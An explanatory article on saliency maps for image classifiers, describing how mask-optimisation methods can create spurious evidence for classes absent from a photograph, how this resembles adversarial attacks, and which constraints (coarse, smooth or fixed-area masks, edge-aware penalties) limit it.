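# Visual explanations for classes that are not in the image: how optimisation produces them and how tests reveal them

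## What a visual explanation of a classifier claims

An image classifier takes a photograph and gives it a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", according to how strongly the photograph counts as an example of that class. A visual explanation is a second picture that marks which parts of the photograph counted as evidence for one chosen class. Researchers usually call it a saliency map, since it gives each pixel a weight for its importance to the class's score. Engineers use these maps to find out why a classifier makes mistakes and to find flaws in its training photographs. However, some methods can draw an equally convincing map for a class that does not appear in the photograph. What has gone wrong in such a case depends on what the map is supposed to show, which in turn depends on how the classifier computes scores from pixels.

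### From pixels to scores

Most of the research on this problem concerns convolutional neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines what each layer of such a network responds to. The network's input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides small learned filters over these numbers and sets every negative response to zero; some layers then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output. Filters in the early layers respond to corners and edges. Zeiler and Fergus found filters in later layers that respond to dog faces, and filters in still later layers that respond to whole keyboards. The last layers combine these responses into one number per class, the class score, written $S_c$ for class $c$. The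 training photographs came from 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so the network gives every photograph 1,000 scores.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. If a classifier with three classes gives a photograph scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the cat and car scores then each fall by two points and the dog score stays the same, the probability of dog rises to 94 percent, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores to generate pictures typical of a class. They also tried using the probabilities, but the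 pictures were poor.

Softmax also cannot output "none of these classes". Even a photograph of a lizard gets a limousine score and a limousine probability, however small.

### Gradients and adversarial examples

The gradient of a class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the image. Each number is the rate at which $S_c$ would change if that colour value rose slightly and the others stayed the same. A single backward pass through the network computes them all. Training uses the same kind of pass to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image varies.

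Simonyan and colleagues explain the gradient using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The gradient of this score is the list of weights $w_c$, and a large weight means an important pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given photograph, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation.

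The gradient also provides a way to change the image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to a photograph, found by maximising the network's error, can make the network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines such an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, well-crafted change that causes the model to give the wrong output.

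*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why tiny changes to an image can greatly raise a class's score. If a linear score has $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. The rise grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. The paper's ImageNet demonstration used an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. With 150,528 inputs and an assumed average weight size of 0.01, the score would rise by about 10.5. If the other scores stayed the same, this would multiply the odds of the class against any rival by more than 30,000.

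Random noise of the same size mostly does nothing because its effects cancel, so the direction of the change has to come from the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are linear enough for the same method to work on them, and their fast one-step attack reliably fooled a wide variety of models. Any procedure that changes an image by following gradients towards a high class score can therefore produce adversarial patterns, even if nobody intends an attack.

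### Three families of visual explanation

In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) group visual explanation methods by whether they use gradients at the pixels, activations inside the network, or changes to the image.

Gradient maps are the oldest kind considered here and require the least computation. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the class score, ignored its sign, and gave each pixel the largest of its three colour values. Such a map shows where a small change would affect the score most. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that a linear classifier's gradient is the same list of weights for every photograph. Its gradient map for the class "limousine" is therefore identical whether the photograph shows a lizard or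 a limousine. The problem is smaller in a deep network, they argue, but remains, and it may explain why these maps often show strong responses in apparently irrelevant parts of the image.

Activation maps start from the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like object parts but still keep track of position. The best known of them is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced. For each filter $k$ in that layer there is a small grid of responses $A^k$. The method computes the gradient of the target class's score with respect to that grid and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight $\alpha_k^c$ per filter and class. It then adds up the grids with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

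$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

On the network VGG, Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph as a soft heat map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

The remaining methods remove parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square the top label remained "pomeranian", but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible, the label became "tennis ball". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, repeatedly dim random parts of the image and average the random masks, weighting each mask by the target class's score. A pixel counts as important if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Ribeiro, Singh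 and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. Fong and Vedaldi use an optimiser to search for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. All these methods must put something in place of the pixels they remove, and the replacement may itself look like something. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas may get the label "balloon".

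These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method rests on assumptions, such as what counts as removing a feature, and that a heat map has meaning only relative to those assumptions.

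### Asking about a class that is not there

Each of these procedures takes a photograph and a target class, the class whose evidence the explanation is supposed to show. By default the target is the class that the classifier rates most likely, but the user may choose any class the classifier knows. Selvaraju and colleagues chose a class other than the default when they studied mistakes, so that they could compare the map for the wrong label with the map for the right one. They also asked a network that answers questions about pictures, "What color is the fire hydrant?" The map for the answer "red" fell on the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" fell on the yellow cap.

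That picture contained some yellow, but a user can also ask for the evidence for "limousine" in a photograph of a lizard, as Wagner and colleagues did to test their own method. An absent class is a target class that does not appear in the image. Wagner and colleagues hold that the right map for an absent class is empty. Selvaraju and colleagues had already built a version of this idea into a scoring rule when they tested Grad-CAM. They produced maps for a classifier's five most likely classes, some of which were not in the photograph, and credited a method with rejecting an absent class if the highest value in its map stayed below a threshold. They report a score of 70.58 percent for Grad-CAM and 60.30 percent for an older method that tended to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes.

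The threshold matters because programs commonly rescale a map's values so that its strongest point appears at full brightness, which makes a map that was nearly zero everywhere look as busy as any other. Calling a map empty is therefore a claim about its values before rescaling.

A visual explanation also claims that what it marks is evidence *for* the class. But a network may have learned that some features count against a limousine. *What is Missing?* (2026) recommends computing a class's map on photographs of other classes to find these features, because they are typically missing from photographs of the class itself. If scaly skin lowers the network's limousine score, a map with negative values may correctly mark the lizard. What a map should show also depends on how the question is worded. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) complain that there is still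 no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and they distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". A photograph of a lizard offers no good answer to "Why limousine?", but it does offer one to "Why lizard and not limousine?", so the map for the second question should be full.

Suppose someone asks for the evidence for "limousine" in an image that contains no limousine, and gets a full map with crisp marks. The classifier may actually use those pixels when it scores limousines, which would be a fault worth knowing about. Or the search for evidence may have created the evidence, as in an adversarial example. That would discredit more than this one map, because if a method returns a convincing map for any class, its map for the right class gives no information. It would have looked just as good had the evidence been missing.

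### Faithful and plausible

People easily confuse three questions about a saliency map: whether the object is in the image, whether the model uses the marked pixels, and whether the map looks sensible to a person. The answers can differ. Petsiuk and colleagues examined a photograph of several sheep in which the network ResNet50 detected a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The photograph contains no cow, so "cow" is an absent class, but the full map is probably right, since the network misclassifies the black sheep as a cow. They suggest this may be because its training photographs contained few black sheep. A full map for an absent class is therefore only grounds for suspicion.

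The opposite case is a map that looks wrong although the object is there. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate map for "car" will mark the road, and a test that compares maps with boxes drawn by people around the cars will count this as an error. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the usual name for such behaviour, *Clever Hans*, to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was in fact watching the questioner's face. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to show that a network trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on face and hairstyle. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. A map that marked the stethoscope instead would have looked more plausible but hidden this fault. When they balanced the training images, accuracy on a balanced test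 rose from 82 to 90 percent.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output, whether or not it looks sensible to people, and plausible if people find it convincing. They write about language models, but the distinction applies equally to image classifiers. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who relies on the explanation of a model that predicts reoffending. They also insist that human judgement can measure only an explanation's plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, describe the same problem as a confirmation bias,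 in which researchers compare maps with what they expected to see because they have no record of the model's true reasoning.

An adversarial photograph shows how hard it is to judge a visual explanation by eye. Selvaraju and colleagues altered their picture of the cat and the dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but a map on the dog doesn't explain why the network now predicts "airliner". The map may still be faithful to the boxer *score*, which need not have fallen much. If the airliner score rose far enough, softmax would still give "boxer" a tiny probability.

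Researchers can test faithfulness without human judgement. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, propose deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how fast the probability drops. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps they made by covering patches of the image, the rank correlation was 0.254, which is low but higher than the 0.168 of one rival method. Jacovi and Goldberg expect imperfect faithfulness because any explanation simplifies the model, so they ask only whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

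Absent classes are attractive as a test because they let us make a fair guess at the right answer before we understand the model, which we otherwise cannot do. The guess still depends on human judgement, since somebody has to decide that there is no limousine in the photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg want such labels kept out of tests of faithfulness, for reasons that the black sheep example illustrates. One way to avoid this judgement is to use the class that the classifier itself rates least likely, although a very small probability may again mean only that some other class has a very high score.

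## How optimising a mask can create evidence

Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for the smallest region whose removal makes a score drop. It is one of a family of methods that adjust a mask, an array of numbers from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. An optimiser changes the mask, but not the classifier, until the masked photograph gets the score the researcher asked for. The mask or the masked photograph then serves as the explanation. This explanation is easy to check by running the classifier on the masked photograph, but the optimiser may have reached the score by drawing a pattern with the mask.

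### The masked image

The mask blends the photograph $x$ with a reference image $r$, which supplies the replacement for whatever the mask removes:

$$e = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r$$

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 1, the masked image $e$ shows the photograph; where $m$ is 0, the reference; and where $m$ is 0.5, an even mixture of the two. Fong and Vedaldi tried an average colour, random noise and blurring as replacements (with blurring, the mask sets the strength of the blur). Wagner and colleagues use plain grey in their method FGVis, which aims for explanations detailed to the single pixel. They also give each colour channel of each pixel its own mask value, so the mask has as many values as the photograph.

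Ideally, the classifier would give every class the same probability when shown the reference. Wagner and colleagues tested grey by computing the entropy of the output, which is higher the more evenly a classifier spreads its probability. The maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.91. Grey reached 6.90 on the older network AlexNet but only 4.08 on GoogLeNet, equivalent to an even spread over about 59 classes, so grey is not neutral for every network. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that a green replacement may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". They call this introduced evidence, and it can arise before any optimisation.

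### Four games

Fong and Vedaldi defined two tasks for the optimiser, which they call games. In the deletion game it looks for the smallest part of the image whose removal makes the target class's score fall. In the preservation game it looks for the smallest part that keeps the score high. If $p_c(e)$ is the probability of the target class for the masked image, the optimiser minimises

$$\text{deletion:}\quad \lambda \sum_i (1-m_i) + p_c(e) \qquad\qquad \text{preservation:}\quad \lambda \sum_i m_i - p_c(e)$$

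The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per pixel. It applies to every pixel removed in the deletion game and every pixel kept in the preservation game, so both games favour small explanations.

Wagner and colleagues play both games from two starting points, which makes four.

| Game | Starting mask | Score sought | Price falls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | ones (the full photograph) | high | pixels kept |
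| Generation | zeros (only the reference) | high | pixels kept |
| Deletion | ones (the full photograph) | low | pixels removed |
| Repression | zeros (only the reference) | low | pixels removed |

The generation and repression games both start from grey. The generation game adds evidence for the target class, while the repression game restores as much of the photograph as possible without raising the class's score. In practice, the starting masks include a little random noise, so their values lie between 0.99 and 1 or between 0 and 0.01.

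For ordinary explanations, the starting point made little visible difference, but it mattered whether the mask was optimised for a high or a low score. Wagner and colleagues generally got sparser maps from deletion, which aims for a low score, probably because removing a few details is enough to change the predicted breed of a dog, whereas a high score requires enough evidence for the class. But deletion can also require the larger region. In a photograph of several seals, Dabkowski and Gal found that a small region with parts of one seal's face and its whiskers was enough for a confidence above 90 percent, while the region to delete was much larger because any seal left visible would still count as evidence.

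When a class is absent from the image, its score is already low, which leaves little for the deletion game to reduce. The problem arises in the games that maximise the score. "Preservation" is then a misleading name, because the formula rewards every increase in the limousine score of a lizard photograph instead of holding the score at its original level.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that penalises the squared difference between the classifier's output for the masked image and its output for the original. If the limousine probability was near zero in the original, this penalty favours keeping it there, and the penalty on size should then shrink the mask to almost nothing. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment.

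In its preservation and generation games, FGVis replaces $-p_c$ with the cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$, which gives a much stronger push towards a target class that starts with a low probability. If that probability is one in a million, a small increase in the class's raw score raises the probability by only about a millionth of that amount, but raises its logarithm by almost the full amount. A penalty per pixel that would outweigh the first gain may hardly affect the second, so the optimiser can keep raising the score even when the initial probability is tiny.

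### One step of the search

Suppose we play the generation game for "limousine" on a photograph of a lizard. Each step has the same five parts:

1. The program blends the photograph with the grey reference, using the current mask.
2. A forward pass through the classifier gives the limousine probability of the result.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of the objective at the pixels of the masked image.
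4. The program converts this into a gradient for the mask, by multiplying each value by the difference between photograph and reference at that position.
5. It takes the price $\lambda$ into account, moves every mask value a little in the direction that improves the objective, and keeps the values between 0 and 1.

Wagner and colleagues usually repeat this 500 times. They divide the gradient by its largest value so that no mask value changes too much in one step.

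The fourth part is the chain rule from calculus. For a score $S$ it reads

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_i} = (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}$$

Suppose a pixel on the lizard's back is 0.8 units brighter than grey, and brightening it would lower the limousine score by 0.5 per unit. The mask's gradient at that pixel is then $-0.4$, so the optimiser leaves it grey. If a neighbouring pixel is 0.8 units darker than grey and the score responds to its brightness at the same rate, its gradient is $+0.4$, so the optimiser reveals it. Both pixels are part of the lizard, and nothing in the calculation depends on whether a pixel belongs to a limousine.

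Fong and Vedaldi used the gradient with respect to the mask to address a problem with linear classifiers, whose ordinary gradient doesn't depend on the photograph. When the reference is zero, the mask gradient multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so it does depend on the photograph. But we still can't tell from it whether the photograph shows the class.

### The same search as an attack

People who want to fool a classifier use nearly the same procedure. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted attacks that caused more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore took the class that the network rated least likely for a photograph and raised its probability step by step:

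$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

Here $y_{LL}$ is the least likely class and $J$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$. The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so with $\alpha = 1$ every colour value moves by one level out of 255 per step. The clipping function keeps each value within $\epsilon$ levels of the original. For $\epsilon = 16$, their rule gives 20 steps. They tested the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and it made the classifier mislabel most of them even at fairly small $\epsilon$.

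If we set the coefficient $\lambda$ to zero and choose the least likely class as the target, the generation game minimises the same quantity as the attack, $-\log p$ of that class. It also takes many small steps, in directions computed by the same backward pass. Wagner and colleagues note that their method without its defence resembles this attack.

The attack can make any pixel brighter or darker, but only by a few levels. A mask can change a pixel only along the line from its value in the photograph to its value in the reference, but can move it the whole way. If the reference is grey, for example, a pixel brighter than grey can fade to grey but can't become brighter than it was.

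Even with this restriction, a mask can raise the target class's score substantially. If a photograph has nothing to do with the target class, fading a given pixel towards grey should raise the score about half the time. In the earlier calculation with 150,528 inputs, tiny changes in the best direction raised a linear score by about 10.5. Changing only half of the inputs would still raise it by about 5.25 and multiply the target's odds against a rival class by roughly 190. The mask values needed are close to 1. Lowering a mask value from 1 to 0.99 moves a pixel that is 100 levels from the reference by one level, which is the attack's step size.

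The number of mask values therefore matters. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), an Oregon State University group's review of its own work, also compares mask optimisation with adversarial attacks. It finds the problem especially severe at high resolution because there are more directions to search. Fong and Vedaldi's usual mask for GoogLeNet had 784 values (28 by 28), while a three-channel mask at full resolution has 192 times as many.

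A mask optimised to lower a score can erase adversarial evidence as well as produce it. Fong and Vedaldi computed deletion masks for 5,000 photographs altered by an adversarial attack and applied each mask to its photograph. In 40.64 percent of cases, the network again predicted the label it had given the clean photograph.

### A linear illustration

A linear classifier shows how much a mask can change a score without adding anything to the image. In this invented example, the limousine score of a lizard photograph is the sum of one contribution per pixel, the pixel's value times its weight, and grey has a value of zero. The positive contributions add up to 75 and the negative ones to $-80$, so the score is $-5$, which correctly classifies the photograph as slightly more unlike a limousine than like one.

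| Mask | Positive pixels | Negative pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 75 | −80 | −5 |
| Negative pixels dimmed by 10% | 75 | −72 | 3 |
| Negative pixels removed | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Dimming the negative pixels by a tenth changes the sign of the score. Removing them gives a very high score of 75, even though nothing has been added to the image. The generation game reaches the same score by starting from a grey image, which scores 0, and raising the mask from zero only where a contribution is positive.

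This works even if every contribution is small. If half of the 150,528 inputs have positive contributions, their average contribution is only 0.001. It also works for any other class with enough positive contributions, which in a large image may be every class. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ per pixel does not separate real evidence from accidental evidence. When the optimiser maximises the raw score minus the total penalty, it keeps exactly those pixels whose contribution exceeds $\lambda$. A high penalty would empty the map for "limousine", but it might also empty the map for a class that is present if its evidence is spread over many weak pixels.

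The resulting map is correct as a list of the positive terms in the sum, because each pixel it marks raises the limousine score. It does not show whether the photograph contains enough evidence for a limousine, because the mask has removed everything that lowered that score.

This defence does not carry over to a deep network, whose filters respond to combinations of pixels. Take a filter that subtracts the right of two neighbouring pixels from the left one and sets negative results to zero. If both pixels are 0.8 brighter than grey, the response is 0, since there is no edge between them. If the mask leaves the left pixel unchanged and moves the right one halfway to grey, the response is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. The classifier now detects an edge that the photograph doesn't contain. Later layers may combine many such edges into something that counts as a wheel or a windscreen. FGVis has a built-in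 defence, a filter on the gradients, that is meant to block steps that create such edges.

### Drawing on a black image

A uniformly black image is the extreme case, because it has no edges, textures or shapes for a mask to select. Wagner and colleagues still obtained an explanation for "iguana" from one, using the generation game on GoogLeNet without their defence.

Optimising a mask can create evidence because the photograph and the reference image have different colours. Before a photograph enters the network, software normalises it so that the average colour of the training photographs becomes zero. A reference image of zeros is therefore grey, and a black pixel has a negative value. With a black photograph, the masked image is grey where the mask is 0, black where it is 1, and dark grey in between. The optimiser can therefore draw shapes by varying the mask from place to place.

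A separate mask for each colour channel also lets the optimiser produce colours. If the mask is 0 in the red channel and 1 in green and blue, the red stays at its grey level while the other two go dark, and the pixel turns dark red. Other combinations give dark green, dark blue, dark yellow and so on. The optimiser cannot make anything brighter than the reference, but greater brightness doesn't seem to be necessary. The pattern for "iguana" was so faint that Wagner and colleagues amplified the mask tenfold to show it.

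If the photograph were the same grey as the reference, the difference $x_i - r_i$ would be zero at every pixel, and no mask could change the image. A black photograph contains no more information about iguanas than a grey one, yet optimising a mask on it can still produce an explanation for the iguana class. All the structure in that explanation must come from the mask, so the optimiser can't have found real but overlooked evidence in the black photograph.

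### Swirls, sky and a tabby cat

Researchers first noticed the problem with classes that were in the image. Fong and Vedaldi found it in the deletion game while explaining photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly and with high confidence. For a photograph of a cup, they optimised a mask to lower the probabilities of the five most likely classes, applying the average colour, the noise and the blur together. The mask added highly structured swirls along the rim instead of covering the cup, and the network no longer recognised the picture correctly.

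In another photograph, the mask should have deleted a pole, but with a constant colour as the replacement, it created sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole in place. The penalties on size and roughness had the same weights as in the method's standard settings, which use blur as the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi thought constant colours and noise cause more trouble than blur because they make it easier to create sharp contrasts.

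Fong and Vedaldi attributed the failures to how networks learn. Networks are trained on natural photographs, so training does not control how they respond to pictures that would almost never occur naturally. An optimiser that only has to lower a score tends strongly towards such pictures. Fong and Vedaldi granted that these artefacts explain part of the network's behaviour, but they wanted to explain how it behaves under normal conditions.

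Dabkowski and Gal, working at the same time, published an even clearer case. Their classifier recognised a photograph of a tabby cat with high confidence. They generated a mask that had a nearly invisible effect on the photograph, and after they applied it, the classifier no longer gave the label "tabby cat", although the cat was still in full view. The mask gives no information about which parts of the cat the classifier had relied on, yet it is an excellent explanation by the rules of the deletion game, because it removes very little and the score collapses.

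This kind of failure can be hard to notice when the mask falls on the object. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that masks from I-GOS, the research group's own method, tended to break the features the network needed without covering all of them. Removing the marked pixels made the probability fall quickly, as it should, but the network was also not confident when given only those pixels. A deletion test alone would have missed this problem.

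### Masks in current research

Researchers still use the same formula. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) apply it to texts and photographs, with one objective that combines the deletion and preservation games. They tested it on the convolutional network ResNet-101 and on a newer type of network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An explanation takes hundreds of gradient evaluations, or about a minute per photograph.

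Brinner and Zarrieß write that unconstrained optimisation of a network's input will "inevitably" produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on, and that the network behaves unpredictably on such inputs. They needed more smoothing for images than for text because an image gives the optimiser more values to vary. They also average over several reference images, partly because a network may treat even a patch of uniform colour as informative.

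One method for optimising a mask lets the user choose whether the optimiser raises the softmax probability of a class or a quantity that depends only on that class's own score. On one photograph of an animal, the softmax version marked only the head and tail, which were enough to distinguish the class from the others. A version that relied mostly on the class's own score marked much more of the animal.

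With the softmax version, a mask can also raise an absent class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose "lizard" has a score of 10 and the other 999 classes, including "limousine", have a score of 0. The limousine probability is then about 0.004 percent. If a mask removes the lizard and all scores become 0, the probability rises to 0.1 percent, 23 times as high, although nothing limousine-like has appeared. That is still far too low for a confident classification. To reach one, the optimiser has to raise the limousine score itself, and if the photograph contains no limousine, the mask has to create the evidence for it.

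Trędowicz and colleagues show that the marked region still depends on what fills the removed areas, even when that filling is carefully designed. Their method, SEAMS, uses a mixture of blurred and heavily distorted copies of the same photograph, partly to reduce artefacts. They caution that the marked region is sufficient only together with that filling, and a different filling might require a different region.

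Trędowicz and colleagues also repeated the optimisation from five random starts. For masks that preserve a class probability, the average correlation between two runs on the same vision transformer was 0.84, compared with 0.27 between that transformer and a convolutional network. They conclude that the differences between networks reflect the evidence each one uses rather than noise in the optimisation. This is a reasonable argument against chance, but repeated runs follow the gradients of the same network and could exploit the same weakness each time, so a stable mask may still consist of evidence that the optimiser created.

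## Constraints that stop a mask from adding evidence

A mask can create evidence when the optimiser adjusts many values guided only by the score. FGVis blocks some of the gradients, but most remedies restrict the mask or change the content that replaces the masked pixels. Nearly all of them have drawbacks, often a loss of fine detail, and they rely on assumptions about what real evidence looks like.

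### Coarse and smooth masks

After finding the swirls on the cup, Fong and Vedaldi changed their deletion game in three ways. They gave the mask only 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges eightfold and blurs. They added a penalty, called total variation, on differences between neighbouring mask values. They also made the program shift the mask against the photograph by a few random pixels, a technique known as jitter. The optimiser now minimises

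$$\lambda_1 \sum_i (1-m_i) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert \nabla m_i \rVert^{\beta} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[p_c(e_\tau)\big]$$

where $\nabla m_i$ is the change in the mask around pixel $i$, and $e_\tau$ is the masked photograph after a random shift $\tau$.

In the linear illustration, a coarse mask raises the limousine score less than a fine one. Suppose each of $n$ pixels contributes $+a$ or $-a$ to the score, with random signs. A mask with one value per pixel keeps the positive half and gains $na/2$. If one mask value covers a block of $k$ pixels, the optimiser must keep or remove the whole block, and most of the contributions inside it cancel. The sum over a block is typically about $a\sqrt{k}$ in size, so keeping only the blocks with positive sums gains an average of about $0.4\,a\sqrt{k}$ per block. With $n/k$ blocks, the total gain is about $0.4\,na/\sqrt{k}$, which is smaller than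 the per-pixel mask's gain by a factor of about $1.25\sqrt{k}$.

Enlarging a mask eightfold makes $k = 64$, so the gain shrinks tenfold. If the positive and negative contributions in the earlier example balanced at 75 each, a free mask could reach a score of 75 and the coarse mask about 7.5. Real evidence is reduced much less. If a limousine fills a block and all 64 pixels count in its favour, the block keeps its full contribution of $64a$. A score of 7.5 still multiplies the odds of a class by about 1,800, so a coarse mask weakens false evidence without excluding it. The calculation assumes that neighbouring pixels have unrelated signs. Where a network responds to broad patterns, their signs are related and the protection is weaker.

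The total-variation penalty discourages fine patterns at any resolution. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta = 3$, which penalises sudden changes more than gradual ones. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 between two pixels has a penalty of 1, while one that climbs in four equal steps has a penalty of $4 \times 0.25^3$, or about 0.06. Jitter removes the benefit of precise alignment, because a pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels loses much of its effect when it moves. A mask over a dog's face still covers most of the face after moving.

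Fong and Vedaldi tested their finished masks by blurring them further, turning them into plain on-off regions and applying these to 5,000 photographs. The class probability fell quickly whether they filled the regions with blur, noise or a constant colour. Finely tuned patterns would hardly have survived these changes, so the masks probably covered regions that mattered. However, the method did not produce useful maps for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties for size and roughness.

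### Guaranteed smoothness and a fixed area

A penalty only sets a price, and the optimiser will pay it if the score rises enough. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, also object that a score, an area and a degree of roughness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a given balance between them means. They fix the area in advance and search only among smooth masks for the one with the highest score:

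$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a}{\arg\max}\ S_c(e)$$

To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the required share of ones and zeros for the rest. It penalises differences so heavily that the optimiser can barely deviate from the required area. To enforce smoothness, it builds the mask from soft-edged discs and gives each pixel the highest value that any disc has there. Ordinary blurring would also smooth the mask, but it would lower isolated peaks below 1. Fong and colleagues prove that their mask never changes faster than the edge of a disc. For example, if a disc fades by at most 0.05 per pixel, the mask needs at least 20 pixels to go from 0 to 1, even if a sharper boundary would raise the score.

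The method repeats the search for mask areas from 5 to 80 percent of the image and selects the smallest area at which the masked image scores at least as high as the full photograph. In one example, a porcupine photograph scored higher when a smooth mask kept only about 15 percent of it. A smooth mask can therefore still raise a score above its original level, possibly by removing evidence against the class.

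The fixed area causes a separate problem for absent classes. A method that must keep 5 percent of the image will mark 5 percent of a lizard photograph for "limousine", because an empty mask would violate the constraint. The selection rule doesn't help, because the photograph's low limousine score is easy to match. This follows from the formula, so a user has to read the score along with the map.

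### Letting the mask follow the photograph's edges

Smooth masks blur the boundary of every object they mark. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced I-GOS, a method intended to produce masks at the full 224 by 224 resolution without adversarial patterns. I-GOS replaces the gradient at the current masked image with gradients collected along a line between two images, which should be less likely to lead the optimiser to a poor local solution. The group behind I-GOS later found that its masks still tended to break features without covering them.

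The successor, iGOS++, adds a roughness penalty that depends on the photograph. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives it as

$$\mathrm{BTV} = \sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\, \lVert \nabla M(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta$$

where $M$ is the mask and $I$ the photograph. Where the colour is constant, the exponential equals 1 and any change in the mask costs the full price. Where the colour changes by $\sigma$, the price falls to 37 percent, and at three times $\sigma$ it falls to about 0.01 percent. The mask can thus be sharp along the outline of a white van against a dark road but must stay smooth across the van's side.

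This assumes that colour boundaries are also object boundaries. On a lizard's scaly back, the colour changes at almost every pixel, so the penalty nearly disappears where there is the most structure for a free mask to use. The group also added fresh random noise to the photograph during optimisation, which helped most at high resolution.

iGOS++ also requires the marked region to score highly by itself. At the two higher resolutions tested, the average score on this requirement rose from 59 to 72 percent. The requirement is a sensible defence against masks that only break features when the class is in the photograph, but when the class is absent, it pushes the optimiser to produce a limousine score from lizard pixels.

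These defences also need many settings. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) lists eleven numerical settings for iGOS++, including the mask's resolution and the optimiser's step size, but none for Grad-CAM. A researcher who adjusts these settings until the maps look right may be selecting plausible maps rather than faithful ones.

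### Changing the reference image

A blurred reference leaves less contrast from which a mask can form shapes than a constant colour or noise does. But Dabkowski and Gal point out that blur removes little from pictures made of large, soft shapes, such as seashores and mountains.

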